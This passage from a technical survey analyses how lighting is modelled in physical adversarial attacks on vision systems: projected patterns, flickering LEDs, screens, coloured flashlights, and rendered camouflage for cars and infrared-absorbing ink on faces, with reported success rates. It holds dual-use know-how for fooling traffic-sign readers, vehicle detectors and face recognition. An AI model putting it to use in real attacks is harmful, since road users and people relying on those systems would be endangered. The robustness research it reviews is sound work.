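Ink reflects part of the light that falls on it, whereas a projector or screen emits light. When the sun comes out, every part of a printed pattern brightens in the same proportion, so its contrast stays the same. The light from a projector doesn't increase with the ambient light (light from other sources), so a projected pattern loses contrast until it is no longer visible.

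### Why projected patterns fade

For a matt surface with albedo ρ, the light that reaches the camera is

E = ρ × (A + P × s)

Here A is the ambient light, P is the projector's full output at the surface, and s is the fraction of that output, from 0 to 1, used at each point of the pattern. A adds to the projected pattern, which is set by s, whereas it multiplies a printed pattern, which is set by ρ.

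*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) used an office projector that put about 800 lux of white light on a stop sign. The table applies that figure to a plain white wall, assuming that the projector and camera both follow a gamma of 2.2 and that the camera stores the brightest area as 1. The last column gives the best straight-line fit from the pattern's digital values v to the camera's stored values.

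| Ambient light | Contrast, brightest to darkest | Stored values | Best gain and offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux (dim hall) | 7.7 to 1 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.62v + 0.34 |
| 600 lux (bright office) | 2.3 to 1 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.32v + 0.64 |
| 18,000 lux (sunny day) | 1.04 to 1 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.02v + 0.98 |

Black ink on white paper would keep a contrast of about 18 to 1 in all three rows. In sunshine, the projected pattern spans only about five levels out of 255.

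The straight lines are off by at most about 0.06, so the affine model describes a projection on a plain surface under even light fairly well. The usual random ranges fail, however, because none of these gains lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and, as with glare, the offset rises as the gain falls. Drawing the ambient light level at random and calculating the gain and offset from it would be better.

The surface also limits the colours a projector can produce. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, an early projector attack, point out that a projector can only add light, so it cannot project black. It also cannot turn red paint blue, because red paint absorbs most blue light. Lovisotto and colleagues note that most projections on a stop sign come out reddish.

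### A projector-camera model, step by step

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, built these limits into the optimisation. Their model predicts the captured colour g at each point x of the scene from the colour f that the computer sends to the projector:

g(x) = V(x) × M(f(x)) + b(x)

M is the radiometric response, the curve that maps the projector's digital values to light. It acts on each colour channel separately and is the same across the picture. V(x) is a 3×3 colour-mixing matrix. Its diagonal entries describe how strongly the surface returns each colour to the camera, and the others describe leakage, such as green light from the projector registering in the camera's red channel. The background term b(x) is the ambient light that the surface reflects. Both V and b vary from point to point, so the model has twelve numbers per pixel besides the projector's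 curve, whereas the global affine model has two for the whole pattern.

The projected values must stay between 0 and 1. To leave room for darkening as well as brightening, Gnanasambandam and colleagues start from a uniform grey light f₀ and add the pattern δ to it, subject to

0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1

In one stop-sign test, they set f₀ to 140 out of 255, or 0.55. With a gamma of 2.2, that is about 27% of the projector's full light, so the pattern can remove at most 27% of that full light and add at most 73%.

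If the attack needs 0.10 more blue at a point on red paint where the blue entry of V is 0.05, the projector would have to add 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 units of blue light. It can add only 0.73, so the captured blue can rise by no more than 0.04. After each step, the method computes the projector values needed for the desired picture, clips them to the allowed range, and runs the model forwards, so that the optimiser continues from a picture the projector can make.

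Fitting the model takes six photographs of each scene. Four of them, one under grey light and three with a single channel raised, show the colour mixing. The other two, one under a brighter grey and one under a pattern that sweeps through all 256 levels, give the projector's response curve.

The formula has no separate camera response, so it is exact only if the captured values are proportional to light. It also assumes a fixed exposure. *GhostImage* (2020) models a projector aimed at the camera itself. It varies the exposure with incoming light and learns a single 3×3 colour matrix from data.

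### What the calibration achieved

Gnanasambandam and colleagues ran 64 attacks, each targeting a chosen wrong label, and 31 succeeded. Success depended far more on the object than on the classifier. Of the 16 attacks on each object, all succeeded on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. The attacks succeeded 17 times against one classifier and 14 times against the other. The researchers attribute the differences between objects to optics, because a projector has little control over how shiny or strongly coloured surfaces look.

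Their most useful test for lighting models compared the full model with an earlier method that applies one colour correction to the whole scene. Both attacked the same classifier, with a book as the object and the same 15 target labels. The full model reached 10 of the targets, including all 3 that the global correction reached. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all seven differing results would favour the same one would be about 1 in 64. This is fairly strong evidence that a multicoloured object needs a response measured point by point, though it comes from a single book.

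An attack calibrated for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800 also worked at ISO 200, 400 and 1,600, but failed at ISO 3,200, where many pixels clipped.

A projector can also cause errors without any pattern. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say that uniform light does not affect most classifiers, but when Nichols and Jasper tested a small classifier on ten toy figures, plain white light cut the average probability of "airplane" from 1.00 to 0.15. A search for the best coloured square reached 0.13. Light of any kind disturbed six of the ten figures, and for four of those the plain white light or a random square did at least as well as the search. The averages for the search include its early, poor candidates, so they somewhat understate its strength. Even so, a projector attack needs a control photograph with the projector on and no pattern. Gnanasambandam and colleagues use one as their baseline,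 as do later projector attacks such as *CAPAA* (2025).

### Measuring the response at each light level

Lovisotto and colleagues projected 27 colours (three levels per channel) onto the sign, filmed the result, and trained a small neural network, in place of a formula, to predict the captured colour from the surface and projected colours. They repeated this at five levels of ambient light and optimised a new pattern for each. Their EOT distribution varied brightness by only 13 levels out of 255 in either direction, because they had already measured the effect of ambient light.

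The next table shows three of the five levels. The colour error is the network's total error over the three channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the attack's final loss, where a lower loss means a stronger attack.

| Ambient light | Camera exposure | Colour error | Loss, YOLOv3 | Loss, German sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 33 ms | 0.020 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 300 lux | 18 ms | 0.017 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
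| 600 lux | 9 ms | 0.011 | 1.80 | 9.12 |

The colour predictions became more accurate as the room brightened, probably because the projector could produce fewer distinct colours. The attack still became weaker. Better calibration would therefore have helped little in the bright room, where the projector was too dim.

The physical tests showed the same trend. In the dimmest light, the attack succeeded in over 99% of frames for three of the four networks. At 300 lux it was much weaker on two of them, and at 600 lux it was clearly weaker on all four.

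In a road test shortly before sunset, with about 120 lux on the sign, the team reused the patterns they had optimised indoors at 120 lux and filmed from an approaching car. The attack succeeded in every frame against both sign classifiers and in more than 77% of frames against both detectors. The team had measured the colours with a webcam but filmed with a phone, so the calibration still worked in a different place and with a different camera. However, the ambient light level was the same as indoors, and the test used only one sign and one projector.

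### Learned simulators and moving cameras

*SPAA* (2020) uses a larger neural network that predicts the whole camera image from the projector's image and a photograph of the scene. Such a network learns the scene from one camera position. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from photographs taken at 18 positions under several projected patterns. Its simulation applies the projector's gamma, reflects the light off the modelled surface, adds the ambient light, and then applies the camera's gamma and clips the result.

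In five scenes, each photographed from 20 new positions, the pattern from *VIPA* caused a wrong label 75% of the time, compared with 58% for *SPAA* and 57% for *CAPAA*. When the goal was a specific wrong label, the rates were 32% for *VIPA*, 7% for *SPAA* and 19% for *CAPAA*.

Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over viewpoints, which is ordinary EOT, rather than from the better light model. In three other scenes, Han and colleagues used the same simulator to optimise over different numbers of viewpoints. The success rate for causing any wrong label was 51% with one viewpoint, no better than with the older methods, and 83% with 12. The tests varied the viewpoint but not the room light, so they do not show how well the patterns work when the ambient light changes.

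Much simpler models can work when the pattern is simple. *Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, 2022) casts a single colour over the scene. According to *VIPA*, the attack simulates this with linear blending and EOT. Hu reports success rates of 97.6% in digital tests, 100% indoors and 82.1% outdoors. An affine model suffices because a plain colour cast has no fine contrasts that errors in the modelled local response could spoil. The cast is also much easier for a person to notice.

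### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Light that changes over time can produce a pattern in the image even though the object looks evenly lit. Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another. If a lamp flickers faster than people can see, some rows collect light while the lamp is bright and others while it is dim, and the photograph shows stripes.

Sayles and colleagues, whose LED attack came up earlier, model the image as

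I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_sig(x, y) × g(y + δ)

I_amb is the scene under ambient light alone, and I_sig is the scene under the LEDs alone at full power. The factor g is the average strength of the LED signal while row y collects light. The attacker cannot know when the camera will start its exposure, so EOT draws the offset δ at random.

The ambient light is a separate term added to the LED light, so a brighter room lowers the contrast between the stripes. Suppose the ambient light gives a pixel 0.10 and the LEDs add at most 0.20, so the dark stripes are at 0.10 and the bright ones at 0.30. If the ambient light doubles, they move to 0.20 and 0.40, and the ratio of bright to dark drops from 3 to 2. Modeling the change as a global gain of 2 would give 0.20 and 0.60.

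Sayles and colleagues multiply the ambient image by a random gain of 0.8 to 1.2 to model small changes in the room light. They then apply a separate random gain and offset to each colour channel of the finished image, stripes included, to cover colour errors in the LEDs and the camera. This is a sensible use of the affine model, because a physical model already handles the light and the affine model only has to absorb the remaining colour error.

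Exposure time most directly limits how narrow the stripes can be. On the phone used in the tests, each row starts its exposure about 10 microseconds after the one before, so an exposure of 1/2000 of a second spans about 50 rows, and one of 1/250 spans about 400, or an eighth of the picture's height. Stripes much narrower than this span blur away. In the tests, the attack produced its chosen label about 94% of the time at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. Across varied camera positions, the classifier labeled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs at 1/2000 and 72% of 194 at 1/750.

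To test the effect of ambient light, Sayles and colleagues kept the exposure at 1/2000 s and varied the LEDs' share of the total light, optimising a signal for each share. The attack weakened as the share fell. As with the projector, knowing the light level in advance did not make up for a weak source. The researchers expect such an attack to be practical only in dim or controlled indoor light.

Attacks that use flickering light also depend on timing, which a single photograph cannot show. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the stripes roll across a sign from frame to frame unless the lamp's frequency matches the shutter's, but fooling a car requires the same wrong result over many consecutive frames. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) covers cameras that merge several exposures into one picture. Pulsed light can make those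 exposures differ, which causes errors when they are merged. A gain and offset applied to the finished image cannot model these errors, because they depend on when each exposure took place.

### Patterns on screens

A screen also emits a fixed amount of light, but its dark glass reflects much less ambient light than a white wall does. If a screen's white has a brightness of 300 candelas per square metre and its glass scatters 5% of the light that falls on it, the reflection in a 500-lux office adds about 8 candelas per square metre, and the contrast is about 39 to 1. On an 18,000-lux day, the reflection adds about 290 and the contrast drops to 2 to 1, which is poor but far better than the projector's 1.04 to 1. A phone that raises its brightness outdoors does better still, until it reaches its maximum.

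*Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) displays patches on screens and describes reflections and sunlight as an added difficulty compared with printing. It addresses them in the usual way, by applying random brightness, contrast and noise at each training step. This works for an even sheen, but a window reflected in the screen brightens only part of the patch, so modelling it requires a local offset.

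Viewing angle is harder to handle. Many LCD screens look dimmer from the side, and a gain can reproduce this, but dark and pale tones also shift by different amounts. To measure those shifts, a designer would have to photograph a colour chart on the screen from several angles. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023), which places a transparent display in front of the camera lens, reports that digitally computed patterns fail if they ignore the conversion from display to camera. The display's colours may not match the camera's filters, and the pattern is out of focus at such short range.

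Photographs of screens can show two kinds of stripes that photographs of paper do not, and *RIFLE* (2025) separates them by cause. Moiré comes from the overlap of the screen's pixel grid with the sensor's. If the screen's pixels appear 1.1 sensor pixels apart in the image, the two grids go in and out of alignment every 11 sensor pixels, which produces bands of that width. If the camera moves back about 5%, the spacing becomes 1.05 and the bands widen to 21 pixels. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) simulates a camera photographing an LCD monitor, with the camera's rotation and the size of the displayed image as parameters, and optimises a small change added to the result.

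The other kind is flicker-banding. *VDFP* (2026) explains that OLED screens commonly control brightness by switching their pixels on and off rapidly, which a rolling shutter records as light and dark bands. Shorter exposures usually make the bands worse. If a screen pulses 240 times a second and the camera reads a row every 10 microseconds, the bands repeat about every 417 rows. An exposure of exactly 1/240 of a second would remove them, because every row would then collect light from one full on-off cycle.

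Both effects act as a gain map that changes with distance, exposure or the brightness setting. Random brightness and contrast applied to the whole patch cannot reproduce this map. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) displays patches on a phone to defeat face recognition. It tests them with a real camera and on commercial online services, but only the camera test exposes the patches to these effects.

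### Coloured light on a printed patch

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a printed patch that is meant to leave a stop sign readable in ordinary light, make a detector miss the sign under one colour of flashlight, and make the detector mistake it for something else under another. The simulation represents each coloured light as a colour mask, such as (0, 0, 255) for blue. EOT samples the mask's strength uniformly, with a weak mask representing a flashlight in bright surroundings.

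Their formula adds the mask to the picture of the patch, although real light first reflects off the ink. Blue light of strength 0.4 adds 0.36 to the image where white paper reflects 90% of it, but only 0.02 where red ink reflects 5%. The formula adds 0.4 in both places, so it predicts blue light on the red ink, where the camera would see almost none.

Outdoors, the results depended heavily on the time of day. An attack counts towards the attack success rate (ASR) only if the detector identifies the sign correctly without coloured light and makes both intended errors with it.

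| Time | Correct without coloured light | Misread as intended | Sign missed as intended | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2 pm | 97.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| Around 5 pm | 83.8% | 58.8% | 96.7% | 48.7% |
| Around 8 pm | 7.0% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 3.6% |

The two low rates have different causes. At 8 pm the coloured lights still worked fairly often, but the detector could hardly ever read the unlit sign. At 2 pm it read the sign well and the flashlight barely changed anything. Randomising the light strength during optimisation cannot solve the daytime problem, because the patch would have to be harmless in white light and harmful in light that is almost the same. This gets harder for any pattern as the coloured light gets weaker.

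The simulation also differed from the physical results under strong light. In digital tests, the attack success rate on YOLOv3 rose from 0.3% with both colours at quarter strength to about 85% at full strength, but with the real flashlight, the misreading attack failed when the light was strongest, possibly because the patch was overexposed.

The attack's success rate fell from 86% in simulation to 46% in photographs on YOLOv3, and from 80% to 37% on Faster R-CNN. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the real light differed in colour from the mask and that they had limited control of its strength. But the headline simulations also used blue and green light, whereas the outdoor tests used green and orange. Simulations with green and orange gave rates of 60% or 70% on YOLOv3 and 46% or 76% on Faster R-CNN, depending on which colour triggered which error. The light model, printing, distance and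 everything else that differed outdoors therefore account for a drop of about 15 to 25 points on YOLOv3 and 9 to 39 on Faster R-CNN.

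## Rendering the surface and its lights

A renderer computes a picture from a 3D shape, the colours on it, the lights and the camera's position. Starting from the surface and its lights avoids errors like the blue light that Jiang and colleagues' simulation put on red ink. Inside EOT, the renderer is one large transformation, and each random draw picks a new camera position and, in recent work, new lights.

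### An image as a weighted sum of texture pixels

For one pose of an object, Athalye and colleagues write the rendered picture as

t(x) = Mx + b

Here x lists the texture pixels, b is the background, and each row of the matrix M holds the weights of all the texture pixels in one image pixel. If 70% of an image pixel falls on one texture pixel and 30% on its neighbour, its row contains 0.7, 0.3 and otherwise zeros. With texture values of 0.9 and 0.2, the image pixel's value is 0.69.

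To obtain M, Athalye and colleagues changed an existing renderer so that it returned the texture position behind each image pixel. Computing the gradient with respect to the texture then requires only applying the same weights in reverse. Every new pose needs a new M and b.

M can also represent lighting. If only half the light reaches the point in the example, both weights halve, to 0.35 and 0.15. Each row can have its own factor, and each colour channel its own rows, so M can act as a gain map over a 3D shape and represent any fixed diffuse (matt) shading, including shadows and coloured lamps. Athalye and colleagues made little use of this. Their listed conditions for the printed turtle include a random gain and offset but no light direction, so an overhead lamp does not darken the turtle's belly in their model.

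In the linear model Mx + b, a highlight can be included in b, but the renderer must compute it for each pose. Light that bounces from one painted area to another is multiplied by both areas' albedos, and no fixed matrix can represent a product of two texture pixels. The camera's tone curve and clipping must be applied separately, after Mx + b is computed.

### Diffuse shading and the angle of the light

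Slanting light spreads over a larger area, so each point of a matt surface receives less of it. For a lamp of strength L,

E = ρ × L × max(0, cos θ)

where ρ is the albedo and θ is the angle between the light and a line perpendicular to the surface. The next table applies the formula to three panels of a car. The sun has strength 1, the sky adds 0.15 everywhere, and the sun shines straight at one side of the car from 30 or 60 degrees above the horizon. The gains are for stored values, relative to the brightest panel, with a gamma of 2.2.

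| Panel | Light, sun at 30° | Stored gain | Light, sun at 60° | Stored gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door facing the sun | 0.87 + 0.15 = 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Bonnet | 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.87 + 0.15 = 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Door on the far side | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The bonnet and the sunlit door swap places as the sun climbs, which a random gain for the whole car cannot reproduce.

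*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) introduced an early renderer with exact derivatives that assumes matt material, distant lights and no light bouncing between surfaces. The renderer describes the light from all directions with spherical harmonics, which are smooth patterns on a sphere that work like the waves in a Fourier series. The derivatives also cover the lighting, so the researchers could search directly for lighting that causes misclassification. Changing the light alone made a classifier label an object "miniskirt" or "water tower".

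### Gloss, roughness and metalness

Car paint and vinyl stickers also shine. A reflection function gives the share of light arriving from one direction that leaves in another. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *GIR*, a method for estimating materials and lights from photographs, use the common microfacet form, which treats a surface as a mass of tiny mirrors:

f = (1 − m) × a/π + D × F × G / (4 × cos θ_i × cos θ_o)

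The first term is matt reflection, with albedo a and metalness m between 0 and 1. In the second term, D measures how many of the mirrors are tilted to send light to the camera. Roughness controls D, so a smooth surface gives a small, sharp highlight and a rough one a broad, faint sheen. F is the share of light that each mirror reflects, and G accounts for mirrors that shade one another. The angles of the light and the camera are θ_i and θ_o.

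The Fresnel reflectance F depends strongly on the viewing angle. For lacquer or plastic, the usual approximation gives about 4% head-on, 7% at 60 degrees and 41% at 80 degrees. A camera looking along the side of a glossy car therefore receives about ten times as much reflected sky as one facing the door, which makes the pattern look paler. Metals have no matt term, and their reflections take on the metal's own colour.

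For a fixed view, light and material, both terms of the formula are straight-line functions of the albedo. So before the camera's curve is applied, even this model reduces to the rule for uneven light, with a gain and an offset for each point and colour. The renderer computes all the gains and offsets from the same lights, shape and material, whereas random draws can combine a highlight from noon light with a gain from dusk light.

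### Learned lighting for vehicle camouflage

Researchers who design patterns for whole vehicles long had to choose between realism and gradients. Game engines such as the one behind CARLA, a driving simulator, draw convincing shadows and reflections but provide no gradients. Differentiable renderers provide them, but the ones in use lit the car with a simple lamp and pasted it onto a background from the engine. In *DTA*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the engine's pictures of cars in flat colours. From a picture of the car in one colour, the network estimates the effects of light as maps, which the attack then applies to any texture. DTA used four maps, two of them for subtracting and adding before the main multiplication. Its successor, *ACTIVE* (2023), dropped those two as redundant and kept one that multiplies each pixel by a gain and one that adds an offset.

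Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, kept the two maps, placed the texture on the car more accurately, and trained under 16 combinations of sun height and fog. They also tested the renderer and the weather separately, measuring average precision for cars on YOLOv3 (lower means a stronger attack). With the older renderer, adding varied weather made the camouflage slightly worse (0.64 against 0.60), probably because the background changed while the light on the car did not. With the learned maps, varied weather made it better (0.30 against 0.42). Images rendered with the maps differed from the engine's by 5 to 7 levels on average, presumably out of 255, but nobody compared them with photographs. On 1:12 model cars, RAUCA and ACTIVE were nearly equal at noon (0.252 and 0.253), RAUCA did better at night (0.137 against 0.242), and ACTIVE did better in fog from a smoke machine (0.163 against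 0.200).

Other papers simplify the rendering or split it between two renderers. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the much older Phong formula and randomly draws the type of lamp, its strength (0.2 to 5) and the surface's reflectivity (0.5 to 1.5). On YOLOv3, which both camouflages targeted, this one scored 0.212 and RAUCA's scored 0.209, so the simple formula did about as well as maps learned from tens of thousands of images. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) renders the road, windows and wheels with a physically based renderer and the pattern with a differentiable one. The pattern is therefore still rendered with simplified light, plus the usual random brightness and contrast. *VFACamou* (2026) estimates the light and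 colours of the surroundings mainly to make clothing blend in. The survey *RenderBender* (2024) lists the physical plausibility of attacks built with differentiable renderers among the questions still to investigate.

### Separating paint from light in R-PGA

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, can replace the simulator's car with a reconstruction from photographs. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, the technique that AdvScene uses to represent a scene as a cloud of coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity o and a colour c. To colour an image pixel, the renderer adds up the blobs behind it from near to far:

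C = Σ T_i × o_i × c_i

where T_i is the share of light that the nearer blobs let through. With a front blob of opacity 0.6 and colour 0.8, and a back blob of opacity 0.9 and colour 0.3, the pixel is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.59.

Ordinary splatting stores the colour seen in the photographs, which already includes the effect of the lighting. Suppose a door with an albedo of 0.8 stands in shade that lets through 30% of the light, so the reconstruction stores 0.24. An optimiser that edits stored colours can raise this value to 0.9. Even white paint with an albedo of 0.9 would reflect only 0.27 in that shade, so the optimised pattern relies on contrast that no sticker can produce.

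The stored colour also changes with the viewing direction so the blobs can reproduce highlights. The optimiser can therefore make one spot dark from the left and pale from the right, which a print cannot reproduce because it has only one colour at each spot. Lou and colleagues traced this inconsistency to baked-in light in PGA, their earlier method.

R-PGA therefore gives each blob an albedo, a roughness, a metalness and a surface direction, and computes its colour with the microfacet formula. The attack changes only the albedo, which is the same from every side. The rest of the lighting model comes from Shi and colleagues. Direct light comes from an environment map, a panoramic image that records how much light arrives from each direction. For light arriving at point x from direction ω,

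L(ω, x) = V(ω, x) × L_dir(ω) + L_ind(ω, x)

V is the visibility, which drops to 0 where another part of the object blocks the light, and L_ind is indirect light that has bounced off the object. If the bodywork hides 70% of an even sky of strength 1 from a point in the wheel arch and reflects 0.05 onto it, the point receives 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. Shi and colleagues find the blocked directions by tracing 128 rays from each point through a coarse grid, and store the indirect light in the blobs. R-PGA changes only albedo during the attack, so the stored indirect light still corresponds to the original paint.

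To attack a car, Lou and colleagues mark the area for the camouflage with plain-coloured stickers, photograph the car from many sides, cut it out of each picture and fit the blobs. Reconstructing the surroundings the same way failed because too few photographs covered the edges of the scene, so they use an image generator to redraw the background to match each new environment map. They then optimise the albedo for 20,000 steps with eight images per step, sampling more often from the conditions where the attack does worst.

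### What R-PGA's tests found

The digital test used 4,320 CARLA images per camouflage, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and views from level to straight overhead. R-PGA reduced AP, averaged over six detectors, from about 0.63 for the car without camouflage to 0.068. The next best camouflage was RAUCA-E2E, from *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024). Its six scores average 0.140, although the published average is 0.133.

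Lou and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The average rose to 0.126 without the separation of paint from light, to 0.107 without the redrawn backgrounds and to 0.097 without the extra sampling of hard conditions. Separating paint from light contributed the most and accounts for much of the lead over RAUCA-E2E. But the images for the reconstruction, the training pictures for the background generator and the test images all came from CARLA. The result therefore shows that the method fits the simulator's light, and it may fit real light less well.

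The camouflage was much weaker against two larger detectors, lowering AP only from 0.899 to 0.742 on DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 on GLIP. R-PGA still had the lowest AP on both, by 1 to 3 points.

The physical test used the patterns printed as stickers on a 1:24 model car, with about 1,200 photographs per method taken from 20 to 50 cm away. The table gives the AP of YOLOv3.

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
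|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

Lou and colleagues report a 6.1-point lead over RAUCA-E2E, which they call the best competitor. Their table shows that ACTIVE was better, and the lead over ACTIVE is 4.4 points.

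R-PGA's scores were no steadier than ACTIVE's across the three lighting conditions, with a range of 0.18 against 0.15. Its lead was largest in normal light, where varied lighting during optimisation should matter least. The physical test therefore suggests that R-PGA's pattern is stronger overall, but gives little sign that it tolerates changes in light better. Lighting clearly matters for some camouflages, such as GCAC, a 2025 method that scored 0.235 in normal light and 0.815 in low light.

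R-PGA was still much less effective on the model car, where YOLOv3's AP was 0.284, than in the simulator, where it was 0.023. The tests used different views and distances, so the difference does not measure lighting error alone. Printing is another likely cause, since the optimisation has no term for the colours a printer can make.

### Infrared-absorbing ink on a face

Near-infrared face recognition offers a cleaner test of a reflection model because the system provides its own light. LEDs light the face at a wavelength people cannot see, and a filter on the camera blocks most other light. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, painted four small patches of transparent, infrared-absorbing ink on the skin. They chose the patches' shapes and positions with a search procedure that used only the system's output probabilities.

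To predict how the ink would look, they multiplied each pixel of the bare skin by the lamp's strength and a microfacet reflection value. For comparison, they ran the search again with the patch pixels simply set to zero, as if the ink were perfectly black. They then filmed the painted face for 35 seconds while the wearer turned their head by up to 30 degrees, about 350 frames in all. The conditions in the table are four recognition networks, and the figures are the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. (The 94.86% for ResNeSt appears as 95.42% elsewhere in the paper.)

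| Recognition network | With the reflection model | Ink simulated as black | Ink painted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 94.86% | 84.38% | 90.91% |
| LightCNN | 83.49% | 18.50% | 28.86% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80.05% | 26.37% | 13.89% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 70.82% | 49.54% | 50.28% |

The last column shows why the drop was uneven. Almost any ink fooled ResNeSt, so the reflection model could add little. On LightCNN, optimising for black ink did worse than painting at random. Averaged over the networks, the two methods both came to about 45%. The search had apparently chosen shapes suited to a much stronger contrast than the camera recorded.

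This is strong evidence that a wrong simulated brightness can waste the whole optimisation, but much weaker evidence for the microfacet formula. Setting the patch to zero amounts to a gain of zero, which nobody would choose after photographing the ink. A single measured gain, such as 0.6 if the ink returns 60% as much light as bare skin, might have recovered most of the loss, but Xie and colleagues did not try one. Like the photographs of the printed turtle, the 350 video frames are also far from independent.

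### The price of a physical model

A car or a face needs 3D capture, unlike a flat sign. Shi and colleagues reconstructed real objects from 40 to 60 photographs in one collection and about 100 phone pictures in another. RAUCA, which uses learned maps, needed 69,120 simulator images to train its renderer and another 40,960 to design the texture.

Computing the lighting takes comparatively little time. On one graphics card, Shi and colleagues rendered 93 frames a second with physical lighting and 120 without it. At 93 frames a second, rendering the 160,000 images in R-PGA's optimisation would take about half an hour, not counting the time to generate backgrounds, run the detector and backpropagate gradients.

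Errors in the estimated materials are harder to allow for. A photograph records the product of light and albedo, so paint with an albedo of 0.4 under a light of 1.0 looks the same as paint with an albedo of 0.8 under a light of 0.5. Shi and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by pushing the estimated light towards neutral white, so a warm lamp's tint can end up in the estimated paint colour. The attack overwrites the albedo in the camouflaged area but keeps the estimated roughness and metalness. If the fit wrongly gives matt vinyl a metalness of 0.5, the renderer halves the diffuse part of every colour the optimiser tries.

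On real photographs of objects moved to new surroundings, Shi and colleagues' method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 dB, an RMSE of about 0.04. Three other relightable splatting methods scored between 11.3 and 14.7 dB on the same photographs, or RMSEs of roughly 0.27 to 0.18. These three methods had larger errors than REAP's 0.110, though relighting a whole object is harder. A physical formula alone does not guarantee accurate colours.

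### Rendered light against a fitted gain and offset

None of the camouflage and face studies here compares rendered light with a well-fitted affine model on the same photographs. Their ablations use weaker baselines. Lou and colleagues removed the separation of paint from light, Zhou and colleagues reverted to a renderer with its own light source, and Xie and colleagues assumed black ink. Hingun and colleagues fitted a gain and offset to photographs, but only on flat signs and without a renderer for comparison.

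The car example gives a rough estimate of the possible improvement. In a photograph taken with the sun at 30 degrees, the bonnet has a gain of 0.82 and the shaded door a gain of 0.42. The best single gain is 0.62, which gives an error of 0.12 on both panels for a grey of 0.6, about the size of REAP's whole error. Fitting a separate gain to each panel would remove nearly all of this error without a reflection function, since each panel is close to flat. Tests on gloss, curved bodywork and views along the side of the car would then show what the rest of the physics adds.

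## Choosing and weighting the simulated conditions

After choosing a lighting model, whether a full renderer or a single gain and offset, a designer still has to choose the transformation distribution. This distribution determines how far the simulated light may differ from ordinary daylight and how much weight each condition gets. Both choices can change which pattern appears most effective, even with the same lighting model.

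### What an average can hide

Suppose a sign stands in daylight in 80% of the simulated views, under cloud in 15% and under a street lamp in 5%. The success rates below are invented.

| Light | Share of views | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 98% | 88% |
| Cloud | 15% | 95% | 85% |
| Street lamp | 5% | 0% | 70% |
| Average over views | | 93% | 87% |
| Worst light | | 0% | 70% |

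Pattern A has the higher average but never works under the street lamp. If the lamp's share rose above 12.5%, with the ratio of daylight to cloud unchanged, pattern B would have the higher average. The ranking therefore depends on the lamp's share, which designers usually pick by hand.

F_i(δ) is the average loss of pattern δ under condition i, and it is low when the attack succeeds. The average objective minimises Σ w_i × F_i(δ) with fixed weights w_i, and the worst-case objective minimises the largest F_i(δ), so the two can lead to different patterns.

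The logarithm in the original EOT objective gives some protection against patterns like A because it heavily penalises near-total failure. Attacks on detectors often minimise the detector's confidence instead. R-PGA does this, so a view in which the attack fails completely has a loss of at most 1.

Averages also mislead in testing, so Yuan and Zhang report an "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds. Across 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, patches that worked in the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow region around it. The envelope would need another axis to cover lighting.

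### How wide to sample

A wider distribution of simulated conditions generally requires a more visible pattern. For example, Athalye and colleagues note that surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifts and rescaling together.

Covering a wider range of lighting can require a perturbation with more contrast. Suppose an attack needs a contrast of at least 0.10 in the stored image, and the light multiplies the designed contrast by a gain. If the gain never drops below 0.8, a designed contrast of 0.125 is enough. If it can drop to 0.5, the designer needs 0.20. If the designed contrast is limited to 0.15, the attack can cover the first range but not the second.

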